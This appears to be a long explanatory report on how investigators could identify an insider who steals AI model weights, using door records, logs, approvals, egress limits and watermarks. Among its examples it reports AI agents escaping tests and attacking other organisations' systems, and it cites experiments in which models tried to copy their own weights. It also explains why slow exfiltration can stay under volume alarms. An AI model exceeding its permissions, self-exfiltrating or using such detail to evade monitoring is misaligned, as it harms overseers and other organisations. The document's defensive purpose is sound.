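Once an investigator accepts that the suspect was allowed to log in, the useful evidence is about what the person did with the access.

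The most informative detail in the logs is probably where the data went. Authorised staff routinely read weights, but normally into the company's own machines. Suppose the logs have a 60% chance of showing the thief sending a large set of files to a personal account, and one innocent employee in 1,000 does this in the same week. The likelihood ratio is then 600. For one of the 300 people in the example, a single such transfer raises the probability of being the thief from 0.33% to about 67%.

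That figure depends heavily on how often innocent people do the same thing. At a company that lets staff back up their work to personal accounts, that rate might be one in 50. The likelihood ratio then drops to 30 and the probability to about 9%. So a clear ban on personal storage, if innocent staff follow it, makes the logs better evidence even when it doesn't stop a thief.

The volume of data read is harder to interpret when the suspect is allowed to use the weights. An engineer who tests new models may read several terabytes in a morning, so copying the full weights would look like normal work. The same volume would stand out for someone who usually reads a few small files. The investigator therefore needs to compare people with others who do the same job, and should ask whether an upcoming model launch or a team moving its files to a new cluster could explain the volume.

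When two engineers have read the same amount of the weights, investigators can distinguish them by what each read was for. Engineers usually read the weights for a task, such as running an evaluation or loading the model onto chips to serve customers, and the task leaves its own records. If one engineer's read at 11:00 was followed by an evaluation and another's by no recorded task, the second is the one to ask about. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a job that crashed before it started.

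A change in a person's habits is useful for the same reason, but only if the investigator knows how often honest colleagues change theirs. A resignation can make such a change stand out, as it did in Zhang's case, but a resignation alone is weak evidence of theft. Eight engineers and executives left xAI in quick succession in the summer of 2025, and even when the company sued over the departures, it didn't claim that all of them had taken something. A sensible employer would check the last few weeks of a person's transfers when they resign, and would expect to find nothing in most cases.

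## What changes when the theft is slow, partial or done by software?

Checking the last few weeks of a departing engineer's transfers works best when the theft happened in a burst, like Zhang's weekend at Apple. If the engineer copied a little every day for a year, the last few weeks look much like the rest of the year.

### A terabyte in an hour or in ninety days

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte. Moving it in an hour means sending about 278 megabytes a second. Spreading the transfer over 90 days lowers the rate to about 11 gigabytes a day, or 129 kilobytes a second, which is roughly what a video call uses.

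The terabyte is only a rough guide. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that developers commonly run models compressed to half or a quarter of their original size, and their experiments suggest that a usable copy could be smaller still. So an investigator who finds that only 200 gigabytes went out can't conclude that the thief failed to get the model.

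A volume alarm goes off when more than a set amount of data leaves a system in a day. The limit has to allow for ordinary traffic. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies that serve models often move hundreds of gigabytes a day in and out of their data centres. Suppose a system sends out an average of 300 gigabytes a day, with a standard deviation (the typical size of the daily ups and downs) of 30, and the security team sets the alarm at 390. The one-hour theft takes the day's total to 1,300 gigabytes and sets off the alarm. The ninety-day theft doesn't set it off, because it adds only 11 gigabytes a day, about a third of the standard deviation.

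The slow theft is easier to detect in the quarter's total. Over 90 days the system would normally send 27,000 gigabytes. If the daily variations are independent, they partly cancel out, and the standard deviation of the total is only 30 × √90, or about 285 gigabytes. An extra 1,000 gigabytes is 3.5 times that. But this works only if the team knows what the normal total would have been, because a 4% rise in customer traffic would produce about the same excess.

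A slow thief also runs the risk of discovery for longer. Brown and colleagues model this with a fixed probability p of detection each day, so that the chance of finishing a theft of T days unnoticed is

(1 − p)^T

If the chance of detection is 1% a day, a ninety-day theft has about a 60% chance of being detected before it ends. This probably overstates the defender's chances, because it assumes the daily chance stays the same however little is taken, and a smaller daily transfer should be harder to notice.

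Rinberg and colleagues suggest that a leak over months or years may also leave the thief with a model too outdated to be worth having. Investigators should still expect slow thefts, because fast ones are harder when a developer caps how much data can leave the systems that hold its weights. Some developers, such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have such caps.

A slow theft has no single time, which is the main difficulty in matching door records to system logs. Over 90 days, all 300 people in the earlier example would have been on the floor at some point, so the door records would not rule anyone out. The investigator has to find the individual transfers in the logs and set a separate time window for each.

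### Presence at every transfer

If the thief had to be on the floor each time, every transfer is another chance to rule people out. Suppose the logs show a series of copies made through a shared account from fixed workstations. If each innocent person is there a fraction q of the time, independently of everyone else, the number who were present at all n transfers by chance is about

299 × qⁿ

The table compares evening transfers, when each person is there 30% of the time, with transfers in working hours, when each is there 85% of the time. The last column uses the earlier assumption that the records would show the thief's presence 95% of the time.

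| Transfers | Innocent people present at all of them (evenings) | Innocent people present at all of them (working hours) | Chance that the records show the thief at all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 254 | 95% |
| 3 | 8 | 184 | 86% |
| 10 | 0.002 | 59 | 60% |
| 20 | almost 0 | 12 | 36% |

Three evening transfers narrow the field from 300 people to about nine, including the thief, far fewer than a single transfer would leave. Spreading the theft over several evenings therefore helps the investigator. But if the transfers happen during working hours, 59 innocent people still match after ten of them.

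In real offices, more people will match by chance than the formula predicts, because people keep regular hours and share them with their teams. If 300 people are present on an average of 30% of evenings, 75 of them could be there on 90% of evenings and the other 225 on 10%. About 55 people would then match three evening transfers by chance, compared with the formula's eight. About 26 would match all ten transfers, and most of them would be people who work late almost every night.

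The investigator can correct for much of this by measuring how often each person is present on evenings when no transfer took place. A match then counts for little if the person is nearly always there. The likelihood ratio for one match is about 1.06 (0.95 ÷ 0.90) for someone present on 90% of evenings, and 9.5 (0.95 ÷ 0.10) for someone present on 10%. The jurors in Schulte's first trial wanted the same comparison when they asked how often he had been the last to leave the vault.

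The transfers may also be less independent than they look. Anyone who stayed late on an evening when three copies were made matches all three, so together they narrow the list of suspects little more than one copy would.

### Scoring the matches

The last column of the table shows the risk of requiring a perfect record. With twenty transfers, an investigator who kept only the people recorded at all of them would rule out the thief 64% of the time, because somebody held a door or a reader failed at least once.

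Scoring each person avoids this, because a miss lowers the score sharply without ruling the person out. For each transfer, the investigator multiplies a person's score by the likelihood ratio for a match or a miss. In the evening example, where each person is there 30% of the time, a match multiplies the score by about 3.2 (0.95 ÷ 0.30) and a miss by about 0.07 (0.05 ÷ 0.70).

A list of everyone who matched at least eight of ten evening transfers will include the thief about 99% of the time, along with an average of 0.5 innocent people. Requiring all ten matches would catch the thief only 60% of the time. Counting matches this way doesn't narrow down the suspects enough when the transfers happen during working hours. A list of everyone who matched at least 18 of 20 of those transfers would include the thief 92% of the time, along with about 121 innocent people.

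No published study seems to have tested this kind of scoring on door records. The closest work concerns a compromised server that leaks weights inside its ordinary answers to customers. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) uses a trusted computer to repeat the same requests and check whether the answers match. A mismatch alone is weak evidence of a leak, because small numerical differences cause mismatches on honest servers too. Across the four models tested, between 41% and 87% of answers from honest servers contained at least one.

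Their method therefore keeps a running score that starts at 1. To take a simplified example, suppose a certain kind of mismatch occurs in 10% of honest answers. The score might rise by a factor of 1.9 when one appears and fall by a factor of 0.9 when none does. For an honest server the average factor is

0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1

so the score has no tendency to grow. The probability that it ever reaches 200 is then at most 1 in 200, however long the monitoring lasts. After allowing for error in the measured 10%, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues put the overall risk of a false alarm at no more than 1%.

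In simulations, a method that adds up weak evidence detected the cruder of two kinds of leak in every run, typically after 6 to 14 answers, with no false alarms on honest traffic. A simpler alarm that reacted to individual words went off on almost every honest run. The method still missed some slower leaks of the more sophisticated kind through all 250 answers.

A security team could use the same method to score its staff as new transfers came in, but it would need a higher threshold. With 300 people, a threshold of 200 could produce one or two false alarms. To keep the risk of a false alarm across the whole group to 1%, the team would need a threshold of 300 ÷ 0.01, or 30,000. Someone who matched all ten evening transfers would exceed it with a score of about 100,000, while someone who matched nine and missed one would score about 2,300. As with the server method, the team would also have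 to remeasure the normal rates whenever conditions changed, such as when a group of employees moved to different hours.

### Scheduled jobs

All of this assumes that a person made each transfer by hand. But a scheduled job could also copy the weights. This is a program that starts by itself at set times, such as a backup at 02:00 every night. It runs whether or not the person who set it up is present, so the likelihood ratio for being present is 1, however many transfers there are.

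Scoring such transfers anyway would mislead the investigation. Suppose the job runs at 14:00 on twenty working days, and the person behind it is on holiday for ten of them. An investigator who wrongly assumed that the thief had to be there would multiply that person's score by about 1.1 for each of the ten days at work and by 0.33 for each of the ten days away. The resulting score of about 1 in 19,000 would nearly clear the thief, while the highest scores would go to people who were at work on all twenty days.

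The investigator needs to find out early how each transfer started. The system logs may show whether a scheduler or a logged-in user launched the program. Start times can also help, because a transfer that begins at exactly 02:00:00 on forty nights in a row was probably scheduled.

Someone had to create the job or change an existing one, though, and the door records can still show who was present at that moment. The forty transfers then give investigators only one event to compare with the door records. If that event took place on the floor in the early evening, each person the records place there has about a 2.4% chance of being the thief, as in the earlier example of a single copy. If it was done over a remote connection, the door records don't help identify the thief.

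If an automated job copied the weights, the job's history is likely to be more useful than the transfer logs. The transfers may all be logged under a service account, while the record of who set up the job has a person's name on it. The investigator also needs the record of later changes. If an engineer wrote the job in January as an honest backup and a colleague changed its destination in April, a record of the creator alone would point to the wrong person.

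### How long the records last

Suppose someone set up the transfer job on March 3 and the company discovers it on June 15, 104 days later. If the company deletes door records after 90 days, it still has the records for most of the transfers but has lost the most important ones, from the day the job was set up.

For a slow theft, a record of the set-up survives only if

retention period ≥ duration of the theft + delay before discovery

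To cover all of a 90-day theft discovered 60 days after it ends, a company needs 150 days of records. Discovery can take much longer. WikiLeaks began publishing the CIA's tools 321 days after they were copied. A year of records would have covered that copying but not Ding's first uploads, which Google found after 19 months.

A company may keep each type of record for a different length of time, and it can match them only over the shorter period. If it keeps logins for a year and door entries for 90 days, it can match only the last 90 days.

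Losing the early records is less serious if the thief made the transfers by hand. Suppose the company discovers a ninety-day theft on the final day and has kept only the last 30 days of records. It can still score the last thirty daily transfers, and even if they took place in working hours, only about two innocent people would be present at all thirty by chance. If a scheduled job made the transfers, the thirty still on record don't help identify who was behind it.

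Old records can reveal an incident months after it happened. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic came across transcripts that an earlier search had missed. They led it to an incident from January in which one of its models had gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system. Anthropic could not have found the incident in its transcripts if it had deleted them after six months. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those. The search found no further cases of similar severity.

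Investigators can't later recreate evidence that nobody captured or protected (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, *Auditable Agents*, 2026). The practical response is to stop all routine deletion as soon as anyone suspects a theft. It would also make sense to keep records of new jobs and changed permissions for longer than ordinary logs, because these records are far fewer and more likely to name a person.

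### What part of a model is worth

A slow theft may stop early because someone notices it or the thief leaves the company. After 40 of the 90 days, a thief copying at a constant rate would have 44% of the weights. That fraction won't run as it stands, because a model passes data through all of its layers in turn to produce an answer.

The value of an incomplete copy is uncertain. Brown and colleagues assume in their calculation, but do not show, that part of a model is far less valuable than the whole. They also count any theft detected before completion as a failure.

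There is some evidence that part of a model can be useful to a thief. In experiments on small image-recognition models, *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) kept the early layers that its attack had recovered and retrained the rest. The more layers it kept, the less training data it needed to come within 1.1 percentage points of the original model's accuracy. These models had at most about twenty layers, so the result may not hold for a language model with a trillion parameters. Most thieves might also be unable to afford to retrain the missing part.

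*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) describes how researchers, with OpenAI's permission, recovered a single layer of some of the company's models almost exactly, apart from a mathematical transformation. One layer can't answer questions by itself. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a review of attacks that copy a model's behaviour, leaves open whether partial copying is always a threat.

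Uncertainty about how much of a model is worth stealing makes it harder for an investigator to decide which transfers to examine. Suppose the model takes up one terabyte, and over three months two engineers each moved at least that much out of the protected system, while 40 each moved at least 100 gigabytes. The investigator would have two people to look into if only a complete copy is worth stealing, but 40 if a tenth of the model is enough, and most of those 40 would have moved the data as part of their jobs.

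Data volume is no help in detecting the theft of ideas rather than weights. Algorithmic insights, the discoveries that make training more efficient, can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen, according to a separate RAND report on protecting them.

### AI agents under someone's login

An AI agent is software that uses a model to plan a task and carry it out, for example by running programs and opening files. At a developer, an agent may work under an engineer's own login or under a service account, and it may pass parts of the task to other agents. If an agent copied the weights, the investigator has to work back through several records to reach a person:

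| Step | Record | What it might show |
|---|---|---|
| The copy | Storage log | A service account read the weights at 03:10 |
| The agent | Log of the programs using that account | An agent was running a test |
| The first agent | Transcripts of both agents | Another agent had handed over the work |
| The instruction | Record of the original task | An engineer's login gave it at 16:40 the day before |
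| The person | Keycard record | The engineer's card was inside at 16:40 |

Only the last step involves a door, and the keycard records to check are from ten and a half hours before the copy. An investigator who checked who was in the building at 03:10, when the copy was made, would get a list of guards and cleaners.

Four links connect the five rows. If each has a 90% chance of surviving in the logs, the chance of being able to trace the copy to the person is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If a link is missing, the candidate set may include everyone who was allowed to start that kind of agent.

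Organisations often seem unable to trace an AI agent's actions to a person. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe an "attribution gap", in which an action has valid credentials but nobody can trace it to a task that a human authorised. They cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. Surapani and colleagues infer that accountability is absent in about three-quarters of deployments, which goes too far, because many of the other 72% may be able to trace actions in some environments. The survey covered organisations in general, so frontier developers may do better or worse.

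The chain of delegation is harder to follow when it leaves the company. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for AI agents, points out that no standard makes different organisations' logs consistent with one another. It also says that determining which human is responsible for a delegated action "remains an unsolved problem".

Agents also weaken rules that compare logins with keycard records. If 200 engineers leave agents working under their own logins when they go home, a rule that flags activity by people who aren't in the building could raise 200 false alarms a night. The rule stays useful only if the logs show whether the engineer or an agent issued each command.

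Investigators also need logs with enough detail about the agent's decisions. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, warns that a log entry recording only that the agent decided to do something doesn't show whether a person delegated the decision or the agent made it by itself. Nian and colleagues argue more formally that if a log leaves out a field that a rule depends on, nobody can determine whether the agent followed the rule, however many events the log contains. For instance, if copying weights requires a manager's approval and the log has no field for approvals, an investigator can't tell a permitted copy from a forbidden one.

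Keeping better records need not slow agents down much. In tests by Nian and colleagues, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record of it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends giving each agent a unique identifier and expiring credentials that it can't pass on, so investigators can establish which agent acted and on whose behalf.

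Even a complete chain is limited evidence against the person at the end of it. Digital signatures can prove that someone's key authorised an agent but not that the person intended what the agent then did, a distinction Surapani and colleagues draw. An engineer who asked an agent to "back up the project before the move" may not have known that the weights were in the folder, or that the agent would choose an outside storage service.

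The agent may also have followed instructions from someone other than the engineer. Agents read documents, web pages and messages as they work, and text in one of these can divert an agent from its task, which is called prompt injection. The logs would then lead to the engineer's login, although the culprit is whoever wrote the text. To find that person, the investigator needs a copy of what the agent read and a list of the people who could have edited it.

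### When no person intended the act

Sometimes an attack can be traced to a piece of software and the company running it, but there is no individual culprit. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its agents had escaped from a security test and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face had already reported an attack by an autonomous agent, without knowing which model was behind it. Cameron (2026) reports in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* that OpenAI had to investigate before it learned that its own agent was responsible. Keycard records could have shown who was at work during the test, but none of those people had ordered the attack.

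In the four incidents that Anthropic described in September, the company had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. People had made the error, so an investigator could still ask who configured the test, but that is a question about responsibility for an accident. Models have also exceeded their permissions outside tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases in which Claude worked around a restriction to reach data, although the company says the cases it found had minimal impact.

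None of these incidents was a theft of weights, but a model with access to its own weights could in principle copy them. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which models attempted this, but cautions that models won't necessarily do the same in ordinary use. The memo argues that organisations should treat AI models as insider risks, because a model can use authorised access to do harm and the usual definitions of insider risk don't require intent. It notes that most existing insider-threat programmes cover only "a person".

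For an investigator, the risk from models is very different from the risk from people, although the memo goes on to call the two "functionally indistinguishable". An agent has no keycard, working hours or resignation date, so most of the evidence in the Schulte and Zhang cases has no equivalent. But an agent may leave a transcript of every step it took, which no human thief does. The transcript shows the order of events and the instruction that started them, though the model's account of its reasons may be wrong.

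Accidental copies may outnumber thefts when AI agents handle the weights. Suppose a company's agents carry out 10,000 tasks involving the weights in a quarter, and one task in 1,000 mistakenly leaves a copy in the wrong place. If there was also one deliberate theft through an agent, and nothing else distinguishes it from the ten accidental copies, each of the eleven has about a 9% chance of being the theft. An investigator would do better to read the transcripts of all eleven tasks before checking keycard records to see who was in the building.

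## Which other records and controls could identify the thief?

Reading eleven transcripts works because the tasks differ from one another. The same test applies to any record of what authorised people do: it helps to identify a thief only if few innocent colleagues would have left the same trace. Presence at the office at midday fails the test. If a record has a probability h of matching the thief and also matches m innocent people, each person on the resulting list has a probability of being the thief of about

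h ÷ (m + 1)

A company can make m smaller by letting fewer people near the weights, or by logging something more specific than presence.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND grades the protection of weights from 1 to 5, according to the strongest attacker a system would probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND offers the levels as rough benchmarks, not a pass-or-fail standard.

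| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Physical monitoring | Measures that bear on insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Guards at cloud providers' data centres | Log of which account opened the weights, and when |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Visitor log at data centres; cameras, guards and ID readers at offices | Uneditable log of every sensitive action |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Two locked or staffed entrances on every path to the machines; regular sweeps for intruders and hidden devices | Insider-threat programme, with screening every six months for people who have access |
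| 4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | Paper and electronic record of every entry; no phones or USB sticks near the weights | Stricter programme modelled on US government ones; occasional integrity tests |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Armed guards; nobody works with the system alone | Protection equivalent to that for top-secret information |

Office ID readers first appear at level 2. The threat model for that level excludes insiders, even though RAND counts them among its biggest risks, and an insider-threat programme comes only at level 3. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, while some were well behind. This informal estimate is now a year and a half old.

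An insider programme relies partly on colleagues reporting odd behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense Department report which found that, in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of exfiltration, people had noticed something concerning before the arrest. To use such an observation as evidence, an investigator would also need to know how often colleagues notice something concerning about innocent people. If the rate were 10% (an invented figure), the likelihood ratio would be about 4. For one of 300 equally likely suspects, that would raise the probability of being the thief from 0.33% to about 1.3%.

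### Fewer copies and fewer people

At level 2, the weights must be on servers, not laptops, but researchers may still copy them to other servers if the copies get the same protection. At level 3, the company keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, perhaps one each for training, research and serving customers, and researchers can't simply add another.

The main benefit for an investigator is that every copy then has a log. Suppose a company keeps read logs for nine of its twelve copies. If the thief was equally likely to use any of the twelve, there is a 25% chance that the theft left no entry, so finding nothing unusual in the nine logs doesn't rule anyone out.

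For level 3, RAND also suggests limiting how many people have each kind of access to the weights. Up to 100 could run their own code on the weights with limited output, up to 50 could use them freely on an isolated network, and up to 20 could make copies. If the thief must have been one of those 20, each starts with a 5% probability of guilt, compared with 0.33% in the group of 300.

Experts disagreed strongly about capping the number of people with access to the weights. Some told RAND that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND's compromise is to have most researchers run or adjust the model through restricted software that doesn't let them read the weights. If the software works as intended, those researchers are no longer suspects when a full copy leaks.

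### Which job read which version

On a large cluster, engineers usually reach the weights by submitting a job, a program that the cluster runs for them. A well-designed system would then keep a chain of records:

1. The scheduler gives the job a number and records who submitted it and what code it runs.
2. The job asks the storage system for a file of weights.
3. The storage system checks the job's permission and logs its number, the file, the time and the amount read.
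4. The network logs where the job sends its output.

An investigator can match these records by job number. Unlike matching door entries to logins, this doesn't depend on synchronised clocks or on guessing when someone left.

Knowing which version of the weights was stolen can greatly shorten the list of suspects. Developers save the weights many times during training, and each saved version has different numbers. If a stolen copy turns up, the company can match it to the version it came from. Suppose 40 of the 300 authorised people read some version of the weights that month, but only six read the one that leaked. If there is a 95% chance that the log would include the thief's read, each of the six has about a 16% chance of being the thief. Door records would add almost nothing, since at least five of the six were probably at work.

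Using access logs to identify the thief works best when the leaked version is unreleased. If the leaked version is the one that serves customers, machines may load it hundreds of times a day under service accounts, so the log will contain many reads that no particular person ordered.

The log must also survive, unlike the virtual machine's logs in the Schulte case. At level 4, RAND recommends sending logs to a separate network through a data diode, which is hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. Someone who controls the machine that sent the logs then can't change the copy.

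### Login keys bound to a device

A hardware security key is a small device that proves it is present at login. The server sends it a new random number. When the user touches the key, it signs the number with a secret that never leaves the device, and the server checks the signature. RAND recommends these keys from level 2 up, with a new check for every sensitive action or after a short interval, such as 60 seconds.

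When access requires a hardware key, the log ties the act to a physical object that someone had to be holding. A shared password, like the one in the Schulte case, barely distinguishes one colleague from another.

Door records are more useful when approving a read requires a physical key than when it requires a shared password, which a thief could use from anywhere. Suppose an engineer's key was used to approve a read at an office workstation at 22:00, but the engineer's card shows no entry that evening. Either the entry record is missing or someone else had the key. The investigator can ask where the engineer kept the key and use the door records to find out who was on the floor.

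The touch also helps separate people from AI agents. An agent that runs overnight under an engineer's login can't press a physical button. If the system requires a recent touch for every sensitive read, a successful read at 03:10 means somebody was probably at a keyboard.

### Approval by a second person

With two-person approval, an engineer who wants to copy the weights first files a request giving the version, the purpose and the destination. A second person reviews the request and approves it with their own key. The approval system then grants permission for that one copy, and the storage system refuses any copy that doesn't match the request. For copies of the full weights, RAND wants several people to approve each one, including a senior executive such as the head of information security.

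Where copying model weights requires a request, a copy with no matching request is abnormal even if the engineer who made it was authorised to log in. Door and login records can't reveal this kind of discrepancy because an authorised user's entries and logins look normal.

A missing approval is stronger evidence of theft when honest reads rarely lack one. Suppose staff make 2,000 honest reads a month and skip approval for 1% of them because of emergencies. If one unapproved theft also occurred that month, there would be 21 unapproved reads, each with about a 5% chance of being the theft. If nobody can skip approval, a read without it means either theft or a serious fault in the system. RAND therefore insists on allowing no bypass, including for changes to security-critical code.

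A thief may also obtain an approval by giving a false reason. The investigator can then compare the stated purpose with what the job did. If an engineer asked to move the weights to a new cluster and the job sent them elsewhere, the engineer has to explain the difference. The approver is also a witness to what the engineer told them.

Approvers who handle dozens of requests a day may stop reading them, so an approval is weak evidence that the request was honest. If the approver was an accomplice, the calculations that assume a single thief do not apply.

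### Limits on what can leave

Developers use egress limits mainly to prevent theft, but the limits can also rule out suspects. In one of RAND's examples for level 3, approved researchers can run any code on the weights, and each may take out one gigabyte of results a month. At that rate, one person would need 1,000 months, or about 83 years, to remove a one-terabyte model.

If a complete copy turns up two years after training, no single researcher could have taken it through metered access. Provided the meter was working, the investigator can set aside up to 100 people with that access and concentrate on the 20 who can make copies. RAND advises assuming that the useful size of a model is a tenth of its stored size or less, because compression can shrink it. At a tenth, the theft would still take one researcher about eight years, which is too long for a copy found after two.

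Egress limits can also give investigators an exact time to compare with door records. When a transfer reaches its cap, the system can log the connection and the minute. If the connection came from a fixed workstation, the investigator can check the door records for that floor within a short window around that time.

At level 4, RAND would enforce the limit in hardware, for example with low-bandwidth cables, and would cap the total data leaving over all connections at about 5% of the weights' size per year. The experts argued heatedly about rate limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to that work.

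### Marking each copy

A company can also make each copy slightly different, so that a leaked copy can be traced to its recipient. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for sensitive research data, with a marker unique to each user or team. It also recommends "canary traps", in which the company gives different groups slightly different versions of a document or a training recipe and watches for those versions outside.

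The same principle could be applied to weights. For each recipient, the company generates a secret random list of plus and minus signs, one for each weight it plans to mark. It then raises or lowers those weights by a tiny amount, ε, according to the signs. To test a leaked copy, the company subtracts the original weights, multiplies each difference by the matching sign on a recipient's list, and takes the average:

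score = average of (leaked weight − original weight) × sign

The score should be close to ε for the right recipient and close to zero for everyone else, because the pluses and minuses cancel out with the wrong list.

Compressing the copy or training it further changes the weights and blurs the score. If those changes are typically 100 times as large as ε and unrelated to the mark, and the company marked a million weights, the typical error in the score is

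100ε ÷ √1,000,000 = 0.1ε

The right recipient's score is then about ten times the typical error. If a match requires a score of at least 0.5ε, the chance that any of 300 innocent recipients would match is about 1 in 12,000. If the changes were ten times larger, the error would be as large as the mark, and the company would need to mark 100 million weights to restore the margin.

This is an idealised calculation, not an experimental result. Real changes may not be random with respect to the mark, so a developer would have to test marks on its own models after the kinds of compression and retraining a stolen copy might undergo. It would also have to check that the marks didn't make the model worse. Marked copies could give slightly different answers to the same request, which would complicate the checks that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues use to detect leaks by repeating requests on a trusted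 computer.

Even a perfect mark identifies only the copy, so if 40 engineers could read that copy, there are still 40 suspects. The mark is much more informative when each copy has its own approval record, because the company can then trace the copy to a requester, an approver and a destination. The company must also obtain the stolen weights, and it may never have anything to test if the thief runs them privately.

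### What developers say they do

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published with the release of Claude Opus 4, describes several of these controls: two-party authorisation, limits on outgoing data and controls on the software that staff devices may run. In its announcement, Anthropic said that two people must authorise access to the weights, and counted more than 100 security controls in all. Anthropic called the limits on outgoing data "preliminary" at the time.

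These protections, known as ASL-3, are aimed mainly at thieves who don't work for a state. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic amended its safety policy to exclude all sophisticated insiders, as well as insiders compromised by a state, from the scope of the ASL-3 security standard. Previously it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. The amended policy treated insiders as sophisticated if they had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights, which includes the authorised engineer. Anthropic therefore did not promise that the standard would protect against theft by such an engineer, though it could still respond to the theft and its logs could still record it.

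Anthropic's later *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, deals with insiders more directly. In it, the company commits to keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It also plans an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would centralise logs of all critical AI development and have AI analyse them for concerning behaviour by insiders, both people and AI systems. For models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research, the policy recommends that developers across the industry limit the harm that even employees with the highest access, including the chief executive, could do, and adopt security roughly in line with RAND's level 4. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own.

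Less information is available about the other two large American developers, OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's statement that its main code store contains no weights does not specify how many people can read the weights or who must approve a copy. The Ding indictment describes how Google, which owns Google DeepMind, combined badge and login records in 2023 to protect confidential files in general, not model weights specifically.

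These are all descriptions of controls, most of them written by the company that runs the controls. Anthropic's policy provides for outside experts to review its published risk reports, but reviewing a report doesn't test whether a log can identify a thief. For level 3, RAND suggests a more direct check, in which an outside team gets employee credentials and acts as an insider. A developer could extend the exercise by asking its investigators to name the culprit from the logs, without telling them which account the testers used. Their success rate would be far more informative than a list of controls.

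### A small, closed room

A developer could let people handle the weights only in a small, closed room, which would recreate some of the conditions that made door records so useful against Schulte. Few innocent people would be in the room at any time, so presence would again be strong evidence.

RAND describes such a room as one option at level 3. Engineers can run any code and see any output, but the computers have no outside connections and nobody may carry electronic devices in or out. Up to 50 people could have access.

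Suppose a theft took place in this room at a known time and the door records show four people inside. If there is a 95% chance that the records would include the thief, each of the four has about a 24% chance of being the thief, compared with 0.37% on the open floor at midday. Cutting the number of people with access from 300 to 50 raises each person's chance sixfold, from 0.33% to 2%. The door records then raise it another twelvefold for each of the four, to about 24%, so they are much more informative here than on the open floor.

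Repeated visits would narrow the list further. If each person is in the room 5% of the time, the expected number of innocent people present at three separate thefts is

49 × 0.05³ ≈ 0.006

That assumes people come independently. Three colleagues who always book the room together would all match, however often the thief took something.

RAND's level 5 adds a rule that nobody may work with the system alone. The rule should make theft harder, but it also means door records for a single visit can never narrow the suspects to one person. With two people in the room, each would have about a 48% chance of being the thief if they weren't working together. But the investigator also gets a witness, which probably outweighs this drawback.

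The argument fails if there is any other way to reach the weights. The thief may never have entered the room if even one administrator can log in to its computers from elsewhere, or if other copies exist outside it, as they usually do for commercial models. If there is only a 20% chance that the stolen copy came from the closed room, the probability that any particular one of the four people inside is the thief drops from 24% to about 5%.

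A mark could show which copy was stolen. If it was the closed-room copy, the investigator could ask the four people on the door record who had taken something out. Electronic devices are banned in the room, so footage of all four people's bag checks at the exit would be worth watching.

A company could eventually keep more of its copies in places like this. In 2024 RAND thought nobody could yet achieve level 5, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that proven technology is enough to build level 5 facilities for running trained models. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts with data diodes between them. Because the facilities would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use. Most customers would still use copies kept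 elsewhere.

### Secrets that leave through speech and screens

Door records are more useful when the stolen secret is an algorithmic insight, which can leak through speech or a visible screen. An engineer can't memorise a terabyte of weights, but might remember a new training method after one meeting. The thief doesn't have to open a file, so there may be no read log.

Door records can show who had access to a secret spoken aloud, because anyone in the room could hear it. Suppose a company has 200 researchers and discusses an idea in one closed meeting, which eight of them attend. If the idea leaks that evening and the door records have a 95% chance of including the source, each of the eight has about a 12% chance of being the source, up from 0.5%. For weights, the log of who read the files would usually be more useful than door records.

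The advantage shrinks as more people hear the idea. If each of the eight tells five different colleagues the next day, 48 people know it, and each has only about a 2% chance of being the source of a later leak. Door records don't capture these conversations. A rival may also have had the same idea independently, which isn't a concern with an exact copy of the weights.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give physical records a larger role at stricter security levels. At the fourth of their five levels for insights, they recommend biometric readers for the most sensitive rooms and an insider-risk team that would compare building-entry logs with travel to high-risk places, unusual meetings and staff communications. This is similar to matching door records with system records, but it uses more sources.

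Twenty experts consulted through a workshop and follow-up discussions agreed that insiders and human spying were primary risks for insights. They disagreed about expensive physical measures such as soundproofing and electromagnetic shielding. Several from traditional cybersecurity doubted that these were worth the money, whereas most from the intelligence world considered them essential against states. A recorder, like the alleged one in OpenAI's conference room, can capture a secret while the thief is absent. A list of who attended the meeting would then point to the wrong people.

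### The cost to research

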